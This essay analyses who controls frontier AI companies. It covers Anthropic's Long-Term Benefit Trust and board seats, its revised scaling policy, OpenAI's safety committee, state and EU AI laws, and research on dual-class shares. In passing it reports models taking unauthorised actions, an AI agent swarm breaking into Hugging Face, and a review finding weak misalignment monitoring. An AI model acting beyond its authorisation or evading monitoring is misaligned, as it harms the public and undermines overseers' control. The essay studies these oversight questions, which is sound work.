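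Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Legally, the LTBT is a purpose trust, which means it serves a stated aim, and that aim is the same as the one in Anthropic's charter. The trustees hold a single share of a special class, Class T, which lets them elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Lichtenberg notes that this share, unlike the founders' share, has no expiry date.

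By October 2026 the trust had filled only three of those four seats, with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the listing. The board's other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

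The vacancy left the board with six directors. The trust's three could tie a vote but not win one, and loops points out that the charter let the chief executive break ties. The trust had the right to elect a majority but had gone months without one, apparently because it had not chosen a fourth director.

The trust also has less control over one of its four board seats than over the other three. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that the director in this seat has a special "designated" status. When the trust nominates someone to the seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the change and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The change is blocked if the employees side with the committee.

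The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority. The founders' share will normally decide another three, and employees decide the last if the committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits, objects to the trust's choice. Founders and employees together could thus overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz warned.

There is a decent case for giving employees that vote. They see the models up close, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. They could protect a good director from a trust that no longer served its purpose. But most presumably own stock or hope to, which gives them the financial interest that the trustees were supposed to lack. They also work for the executives whom a new director might want to restrain. At OpenAI in 2023, staff used their power to bring the chief executive back.

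The trust has no direct power over models. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or setting strategy. They exert influence by choosing directors and giving advice. This is hard to reconcile with Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, which reports that the trust can block important decisions.

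The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops presumes this notice is meant to let the trust stop a step it dislikes by acting through its directors. If so, the trust's veto is indirect and only as reliable as those directors.

It would also be slow. Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider dangerous. They can advise against it, urge their directors to object, and replace those directors if they disagree, which may involve an employee vote over the designated seat. The new majority can then instruct the chief executive. This could easily take weeks, whereas OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that its safeguards were sufficient. The trustees might also learn of a release only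 when the company chose to tell them, since neither example of advance notice is an ordinary product release.

Anthropic meant the trust to influence leaders' incentives, not to work as an emergency brake. It said in 2023 that the trust would mainly ensure that leaders had reasons to test models carefully instead of rushing to be first, and that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Choosing directors is a sensible tool for that purpose, but it leaves the release decision with management and the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the prospectus as showing who can pause a release, which is more than Frazier had found. He also thinks investors should test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

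OpenAI has the better design on paper for stopping one bad release, because its committee can act on a single model while Anthropic's trust can only affect who sits on the board. The trust may be better placed to change the direction of a company whose leaders have stopped caring about safety, because its trustees are not also directors of the company.

### Who chooses the trustees, and on what terms

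A body that fills its own vacancies can drift from its purpose. If four trustees who dislike conflict choose a fifth who dislikes it too, nobody outside the trust can correct them. Defenders can reply that the obvious alternatives are worse, since shareholders would have a reason to pick trustees who favour a higher share price, and executives to pick people unlikely to challenge them. That is a good argument against letting shareholders choose, but it does less to show that the present trustees are free of the company's influence.

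That became harder to believe in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he had been soft on the company. But a trustee who might later want a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning shares. Barring trustees from joining the company for some years after they leave the trust would remove most of that temptation.

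The one-year terms are a further weakness, because they make it as easy for the trustees to drop a colleague who keeps raising awkward questions as one who does little work. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms so that no president can quickly replace them all. A term somewhere between one and 14 years would probably suit a trust that may have to resist the same executives for a decade.

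Critics have also complained for years that the agreement governing the trust is unpublished. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops still could not find how stockholders would overrule it. The charter contained no provision for this, so loops inferred that the power had to be in the unpublished agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might even govern how the trust chooses its directors.

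Anthropic has a reasonable defence of the override itself. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to repair mistakes without the trustees' consent. It also raised the required stockholder majority as the trust gained power, so that the structure would become harder to undo as the stakes grew. The prospectus has since clarified the terms, which include a kill switch that requires 85% of the ordinary shareholders' votes.

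None of this explains why the agreement should be secret. A commitment device works partly by convincing other people that the promise will hold, and they cannot judge that without reading the terms. If the agreement is as strong as Anthropic implies, publishing it would do the company little harm and would answer its critics better than any summary. Some legal scholars worry instead that mission guardians have too much power, and they would also need the agreement to make their case.

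### Expertise and information

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three better than the first. Christiano and Jason Matheny, who then ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gave the original trust some knowledge of AI risk, but both have left. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted Shah, the trust's chair, praising Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs. Stubbs, the newest trustee, has useful experience writing about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI, but he is not a specialist in whether a model might deceive its testers.

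The board has a similar gap. KSL reported that the members of its safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an AI researcher. But someone who runs a drug company has long experience of waiting for trial results before selling a product, and of hearing that a promising one has failed. That experience might be more useful in a crisis than the ability to read a technical paper. The trustees can also consult specialists, and their main task is to judge directors rather than models.

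This defence is partly right, but it assumes that the overseers will know when to call a specialist. The company's researchers might disagree about whether a test result was alarming, and the chief executive would present one side. A committee without technical members would struggle to tell whether it had heard the other side. OpenAI's committee, which includes Kolter and Christiano, is much better equipped to judge this.

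An expert such as Christiano can pick apart a flawed safety report, but he can't examine a result he never sees. Caputo found this problem built into OpenAI's procedure in 2024. The chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) after consulting the board, and they rotated every year. Nothing in the framework protected them from removal. If the Preparedness Team found a risk and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing. The board relied on information from groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.

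The 2025 memorandum improved on this by letting Kolter see whatever safety information reaches the company's directors, but it doesn't guarantee that the information will reach them. The advance notice that Anthropic must give its trust has the same limitation. In terms of the earlier formula, both companies have worked harder on *a*, the enforcer's freedom to act, than on *f*, its chance of finding out.

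### Safety units that answer to the board

Caputo proposes to fix this by copying features of independent government agencies. The Federal Reserve can raise interest rates before an election because the president can't easily dismiss its governors and because it funds itself from the interest on its holdings instead of asking Congress for money. Caputo would give teams such as the SAG and the Preparedness Team similar protection. The board would have to ratify appointments, the chief executive could not remove members at will, and the teams would draw on a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. The teams would report directly to the board.

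OpenAI's history gives some support to the idea. By October 2024, according to Caputo, almost half of its AI safety researchers had left since the board that dismissed Altman was replaced, and the company had largely dismantled their teams. The researchers may have left for several reasons, but once a company dismantles a safety team, its board can no longer get an independent account of a model's dangers from that team.

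Caputo admits that the plan would slow companies down and leave less money for pursuing the benefits of AI. He also thinks outside regulation would remain necessary. A less obvious risk is that safety staff could become isolated. They often learn about problems because engineers mention them in passing, and engineers may become guarded with colleagues who have direct access to the directors. Internal auditors at banks have long faced this difficulty, and most banks have decided that internal auditing is worthwhile despite it.

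The plan would also depend on the independence of the board receiving the reports. Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, so a safety unit that reported to the full board would still report partly to management. It would do better to report to the safety and risk committee, with a copy to the trustees. At OpenAI the natural recipient is the SSC, because its chair has no seat on the company's board. Either company would also have to define the protected fund broadly enough to cover computing power, because a chief executive who cannot dismiss the safety staff could still leave them too little of it to test the next model properly.

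## The view that competition and law outweigh both

Some observers think that a company with a cautious chief executive, an independent board and a well-funded safety team would still end up behaving much like competitors with none of these. If it alone held back a model, it would lose customers, money and staff, and the public would face nearly the same danger from other companies' models. In this view, only a change in competition or the law would make much difference.

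The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein argued in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024) that it "does no good" for OpenAI or Anthropic to move cautiously if companies such as Google and Microsoft rush ahead. They also expected competition to weaken unusual legal structures. Companies that promise investors higher returns can raise more money for computing power and lure away engineers, so a nonprofit has to become more like them to keep up. OpenAI restructured in 2025 to raise money more easily, which fits that prediction.

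### A race between two companies

In an invented example, companies A and B have each finished a model that may be dangerous. Each can hold its model back until the safeguards are ready or release it now. Higher numbers mean a better result for the company.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

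Company A does better by releasing whether company B holds back (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to wait doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

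A law can solve this problem. If a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any company that releases without safeguards, the payoff for releasing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the payoff for releasing alongside the other company falls from 1 to −1. Holding back is then the better choice whether or not the other company releases, regardless of who runs the company.

The table doesn't prove that leaders are irrelevant, because a chief executive who cared enough about safety to add 2 to the value of holding back would also wait, whatever the rival did. The stronger claim is that even a leader who cared only about the public should release.

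Whether one company's restraint makes the public safer depends on how it changes the total risk. Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to release a model, and each release has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both release, the total risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If only B releases, it is 5%, so A's restraint cuts the risk nearly in half. Holding back would make the public less safe only if it nearly doubled the risk from B's model, to more than 9.75%, perhaps because A could no longer afford safety research that B had been copying. This could happen, but a company that profits from releasing models has an obvious motive to believe that it would.

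### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic adopted a version of this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with much narrower conditions.

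| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | When a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs stronger security, until that security is ready | When it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model but no strong argument that the risk is contained, or when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
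| If a released model lacks the required safeguards | Use interim measures or, if those fail, withdraw the model | Keep protections at least as strong as the existing ones; no automatic withdrawal |
| If a rival is careless | A footnote allows Anthropic to lower its safeguards, if it admits the overall risk and urges the US government to act | No promise to delay |
| Who approves changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

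A "highly capable" model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The new conditions for delay apply when Anthropic is clearly winning the race or when every serious rival is careful. They don't apply in a close race with a careless rival, when a promise to wait would be hardest to keep.

Anthropic described its reason as a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also cited a lack of effective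 regulation.

Another argument inside Anthropic had less to do with rivals. Protecting a model from theft by a powerful state might take years, so admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company into a very long pause. That gave staff a strong reason to find that no model had crossed one. The policy's lead drafter reported feeling this pressure but did not think the company had given in to it. Strict rules create this pressure, but Anthropic could also have reduced it by letting outsiders with no stake in the answer judge whether a model had crossed a threshold.

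The rewrite also added some checks. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and decide what to do about the models it covers. But if they want to go ahead largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, the February version also required explicit approval from the board and the trust. That gave the trustees something close to a direct vote on a model in the situation where the promise to delay no longer applies. The company can rewrite this term too, and it had issued four further versions by July.

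Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now doubt that any AI company's safety commitments are worth much. Other critics recalled employees describing the old policy as binding. Defenders reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that its footnote about careless rivals was public. Both points are true, but the footnote applied only if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic did not invoke the footnote when it dropped the general promise.

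The episode is the best single piece of evidence that competition can outweigh both leaders and structure. Anthropic dropped the promise even though Dario Amodei ran the company before and after the change, the Long-Term Benefit Trust was in place, and the policy required the board to consult the Trust.

But the evidence is limited. Anthropic changed its promise, but there is no public case of a model that went ahead under the new version and would have been stopped under the old one. Anthropic also had plenty of competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so having competitors can't fully explain the change. By 2026 the higher thresholds were much closer, which made the promise harder to keep, and regulation that might have bound other developers was not in place. Another chief executive might have kept the promise for longer, or a trust with a veto over the policy might have blocked the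 change.

### Calls for rules that bind everyone

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed. The signatories included Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, Fortune (2026) reported. These leaders already had more say than almost anyone over how fast their companies moved. Presumably they thought that influence was not enough, or were willing to slow down only if their competitors had to as well.

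Amodei set out his own plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
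3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei said some forms of the second step would need government support.

Mowshowitz found the same position in Anthropic's prospectus: the company will host the evaluators, but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei says this same process could outrun human control. A company in this position has good reason to want the whole industry to slow down, but little reason to do so alone.

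In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but called for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that under this legislation, government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block a company from releasing a dangerous one or even using it internally. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. Amodei argued against relying on self-regulation alone because "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public.

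In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Slowing every company down could help it stay ahead. That is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, though it doesn't make the rules a bad idea. The November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. However, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI repeated the call for guardrails.

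### Slowing down alone

The same November essay contained some of the best evidence against the competition argument. Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' abilities to alignment and related work. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones.

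No law required any of this, and no rival had agreed to do the same. Amodei announced the delay only 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the initial public offering as the largest on record. A chief executive who thought only about competition would probably have chosen a different time to tell new shareholders about a product delay.

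Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused some training in the summer, after their models took unauthorised actions, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter for those pauses. If they were right, pressure from staff can slow a company without any change in its leader, its charter or the law.

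These delays were short, however. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, and even one year is nearly nine times as long as six weeks. In the payoff table, every delay looks equally damaging to the company, but one with popular products can probably survive a delay of a few weeks. If it delayed for a year, it might lose its lead and the revenue it needs to train its next model. Competition therefore seems to limit how long a company can delay on its own, while its leaders choose how much of that time to use.

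Leaders may also be able to change the race itself. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has an interest in believing it. But companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, so recruiting pressure could plausibly spread measures that require little sacrifice, though it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up a year's lead.

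### What the law fixes

Some rules already apply whoever is in charge. A law can set its own safety standard, or it can hold a company to a framework the company wrote. The American laws mostly take the second approach.

| Law | Main duties | Who sets the standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Mostly the company | In force since January 2026 |
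| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties on frameworks and incidents | Mostly the company | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | The law in broad terms; companies supply much of the detail | Duties began in August 2025, and enforcement powers a year later |

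SB 53 makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework. The law's main requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for these companies. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives. The publicity and the risk of further legal trouble would probably worry the company more than the fine.

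SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its broader promise to pause. It also may not enforce the Anthropic document that outsiders know best, because Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

New York came closer to setting a standard. The bill its legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own framework allowed the release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's.

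EU law goes further than either state's because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks whatever their own policies say. The European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover and can restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. But the term "systemic risk" leaves much to interpretation, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lets companies define their own levels of acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from these duties.

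Company leaders also have some influence on the laws. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for all three laws. Legislators can learn from voluntary promises what is practical, and leaders who weaken those promises may also weaken later laws.

Courts can hold companies to a standard that the companies did not write. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Replacing Sam Altman would not end the case. Lawsuits usually follow harm, so they would be little use after a catastrophe, but the prospect of being sued could make a company more careful beforehand.

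Outside reviewers can find problems earlier. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

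Reviewers like these make it more likely that someone outside the company will discover a problem. Discovering problems was the weaker part of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal checks. But neither arrangement lets the reviewers stop a release, so their findings matter only if the company's leaders, its overseers or a government act on them.

A federal law like the one Amodei wants would add the power to block dangerous models. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Any such law would need to limit the government's discretion, since officials could also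 use that power to make a company drop its safeguards. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

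## Whether founder control protects a mission or entrenches a leader

Until a federal law like that exists, a company that slows down alone has to justify the delay to its investors, unless its founders have enough votes to ignore them. Some people consider that freedom a cautious company's best protection, while others think it lets a careless founder escape correction. Dual-class shares are a legal structure whose purpose is to keep particular leaders in charge, so they combine the two sides of the argument about leaders and structures. They are common enough that economists have compared hundreds of companies that have them with thousands that don't.

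### Two theories of founder control

In an influential 2016 case for founder control, the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argued that a founder may have an idiosyncratic vision, meaning a plan whose value the founder can see but cannot prove to investors. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) quotes their view that control protects such a founder from "midstream investor doubt". A chief executive who holds back a model over worrying test results is in much the same position, because investors can see the lost sales at once but cannot see any accident the delay prevented.

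Adams and Ferreira summarise a model of this idea by Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao. In it, a founder chooses between a project whose value is clear early and a more valuable one that looks worse for the first few years. If every share has one vote, the founder can lose control after a disappointing year with the slower project, and so picks the quicker one. Extra votes remove that fear, but they also let an untalented founder coast without losing the job.

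Musk made a version of this argument at Tesla, where he has no special shares. He told investors that he wasn't comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. Whether that is a reason to give him more or fewer votes depends on one's view of his judgement.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, also law professors, set out the opposing theory in 2017. They accept that founder control may be worthwhile when a company first lists. But a founder's special insight tends to matter less as the company matures, and founders usually sell some of their shares to spread their wealth. If they sell the shares with few votes, they keep control while bearing less of the cost of their own mistakes and indulgences. The gap between their voting power and their ownership then widens, and nothing forces it to close unless the company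 has a sunset clause that ends the extra voting rights.

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, combine the two theories in a simple equation, which in slightly different notation is:

value of a dual-class company = value of a similar ordinary company + *V* − *C*

*V* is the value gained by protecting the founder's vision and leadership, and *C* is the value lost by letting the founder put personal interests first. In an invented example, *V* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.2 when the company lists, so founder control adds a net 0.4. Seven years later, *V* has fallen to 0.2 and *C* has risen to 0.4, so founder control subtracts a net 0.2. Both theories can therefore be right about the same company at different ages.

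They may also be harder to separate than the equation suggests. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019) models the personal benefits of control as part of what motivates a founder to work hard. Founders would have less reason to attempt the difficult part if shareholders could dismiss them once it was over.

### Working out the wedge

In Bebchuk and Kastiel's theory, the size of the wedge between a controller's voting power and economic stake matters. At SpaceX, Musk has a 42% economic stake and roughly 82% of the votes, a wedge of about 40 percentage points.

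Anthropic's wedge is harder to calculate because its October filing didn't give the total number of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts the seven founders' combined holdings at about 1.69 billion shares on 30 September, including a small number of options and stock units due within 60 days. He estimates the total from Anthropic's statement in the filing that the 846.8 million shares it put into its Public Benefit Fund were 5% of the company. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares, of which the founders own about 10%.

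That total is "fully diluted", meaning it counts employees' options and Amazon's convertible notes as if they were already shares. It also predates the listing, when Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company also sold about $26 billion of stock privately at the same time. If those buyers also paid $83 a share, Anthropic issued roughly 1.4 billion new shares in total, and the founders now own about 9% on a fully diluted basis.

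The founders' stake is larger if only existing shares are counted. Anthropic ended its first day of trading at $97.17 a share and a value of $1.27 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). That implies about 13.1 billion shares, of which the founders hold nearly 13%. This is probably the better figure to compare with Musk's and Zuckerberg's, which also appear to be percentages of existing stock.

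The founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes. That share alone gives a wedge between votes and ownership of about 37 points if the founders own 13% of the company, or 41 if they own 9%. They can also vote their ordinary stock, which splits the other 49.9% of votes with the rest of the voting stock. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but Zinner notes that both hold a class with no general vote. Excluding those shares, a 13% stake is about 18% of the voting stock. If all seven founders vote the same way, this adds nearly nine points, bringing them to about 59% of the votes and the wedge to about 46 points.

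| Controller | Economic share | General votes | Wedge | Controller's part of a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk at SpaceX | 42% | About 82% | 40 points | $420 million |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 13.5% | 60.8% | 47 points | $135 million |
| Anthropic's seven founders, special share only | 13% | 50.1% | 37 points | $130 million, or about $18 million each |
| The same founders, with their ordinary stock | 13% | About 59% | 46 points | The same |

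The last column shows why Bebchuk and Kastiel worry. A decision that wastes $1 billion of shareholders' money costs Musk $420 million but costs each Anthropic founder only about $18 million. If the founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, their joint stake will fall to about 2.5%, each will bear less than $4 million of such a loss, and the wedge from the special share alone will be nearly 48 points. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding.

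For the public, though, the same numbers may be reassuring. A founder with a small economic stake bears little of a loss, but also gains little from a rushed release that adds $1 billion to the company's value. Musk, by contrast, would gain $420 million. Founders may care more about winning or being proved right than about money, but a low economic stake doesn't obviously endanger anyone except shareholders.

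The wedge also overstates the Anthropic founders' control in one respect, since their votes, unlike Musk's, elect only a minority of the board.

All of these wedges are large compared with those at the companies researchers have studied. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick built the first comprehensive dataset of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders at those companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights, a wedge of 20 points, or about half of Musk's. If the effects of a wedge grow with its size, the average results in the research will understate them for an AI company.

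### How long protected leaders last

If dual-class shares entrench chief executives, those executives should stay in office longer. Aran and colleagues tested this on venture-backed American companies that listed between 2002 and 2020. They compared 79 dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar size, age and industry, and followed both groups until July 2025.

The study used survival analysis, a method from medical research, because many of the chief executives were still in office when it ended in July 2025. Leaving them out would have removed the longest-serving executives, and treating July 2025 as their last month would have understated their tenures. For each period after listing, the method calculates the share of remaining executives who left, then combines these rates. If 10% leave in the first year and 20% of the rest leave in the second, 72% (0.9 × 0.8) remain after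 two years. The median tenure is the point at which the share remaining falls to 50%.

That point came 5.6 years after listing at dual-class companies and 4.4 years after listing at single-class ones. Takeovers rather than entrenchment explained the gap. Acquirers bought 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones, and a takeover usually ends the chief executive's tenure. Boards replaced chief executives, or the executives resigned, at almost the same rate in both groups, between 7% and 8% a year.

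Chief executives protected by dual-class shares lose their jobs over poor results about as often as other chief executives. Aran and colleagues estimate that 66% of departures at dual-class companies would not have happened if the company had performed well, compared with 59% at ordinary companies. This difference could be due to chance. Neither the chief executive's share of the votes nor the size of the gap between voting power and ownership changed the link between poor performance and departure.

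When the ride-hailing company Lyft listed in 2019, its two founders held shares carrying 20 votes each, which gave them about 48% of the votes. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that they would govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years later Logan Green, one of the founders, stepped down as chief executive, and Lyft replaced him with an outsider. Aran and Pollman argue in *Ousted* that the wider debate about founders' power has overlooked how many founders have been forced out.

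Adams and Ferreira reached a similar result with a much larger sample of 3,290 American listings from 2000 to 2025, including 466 dual-class companies. Over the ten years after listing, the chief executive's expected time in office was 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 at an ordinary one. For founder chief executives, the difference was seven weeks, with a margin of uncertainty from six months less to nine months more. Founders stayed 1.12 years longer than other chief executives, whether or not they had special shares.

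Some of their other comparisons are consistent with entrenchment. Among companies still listed after seven years, 75% of founder chief executives at dual-class companies had kept the job, against 67% at ordinary ones. When they looked only at listings up to 2015, average tenure was also longer at dual-class companies. Older listings give long tenures more time to show up, but the cut-off is arbitrary. These methods could therefore miss a modest entrenchment effect, particularly one that only appears after a decade.

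The share-price evidence also hints at some entrenchment. When a dual-class company in the study by Aran and colleagues announced that it was replacing its chief executive, its shares tended to rise, while those of ordinary companies stayed flat or fell. One explanation is that extra votes make leaders harder to replace, so companies replace them only when investors expect a large improvement. If so, some leaders stayed when they should have been replaced.

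These findings are less reassuring about Musk and Zuckerberg, who each hold a clear majority of the votes alone. Lyft's founders fell just short of a majority, so a determined group of other shareholders could in principle outvote them. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still running their dual-class companies 11 years after listing, and suggest that the common belief in entrenchment may come from a few extreme examples. Zuckerberg, still running Meta 14 years after its listing, is one of those examples, and evidence that he is unusual doesn't show that anyone could remove him.

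The clearest difference between the two groups is the effect on takeovers, which matters least at this scale. A small company with a safety mission might well lose that mission if it were bought. But few buyers could afford Anthropic, which was worth around $1.1 trillion the day after it listed, and competition authorities would probably object to most of those that could.

Aran and colleagues did find one group of shareholders whose votes mattered. Chief executives were more likely to leave later when venture capital investors held a larger share of the votes at listing. Anthropic faces little of this pressure because no venture firm owns more than 5% of it, and its two largest outside shareholders have no general vote.

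### A premium that fades

How much investors will pay for shares is a second test of the two theories. Most studies measure this with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. A higher Q means investors expect the company to get more value from its assets.

The early results favoured the entrenchment theory. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that companies were worth less as the gap between insiders' voting power and their economic stake grew. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie then studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003 to see how that value might be lost. As the gap grew, investors put a lower value on each dollar of the company's cash, the chief executive's pay rose, and investors reacted worse to the company's acquisitions. Management was also less likely to abandon an acquisition after investors reacted badly to it.

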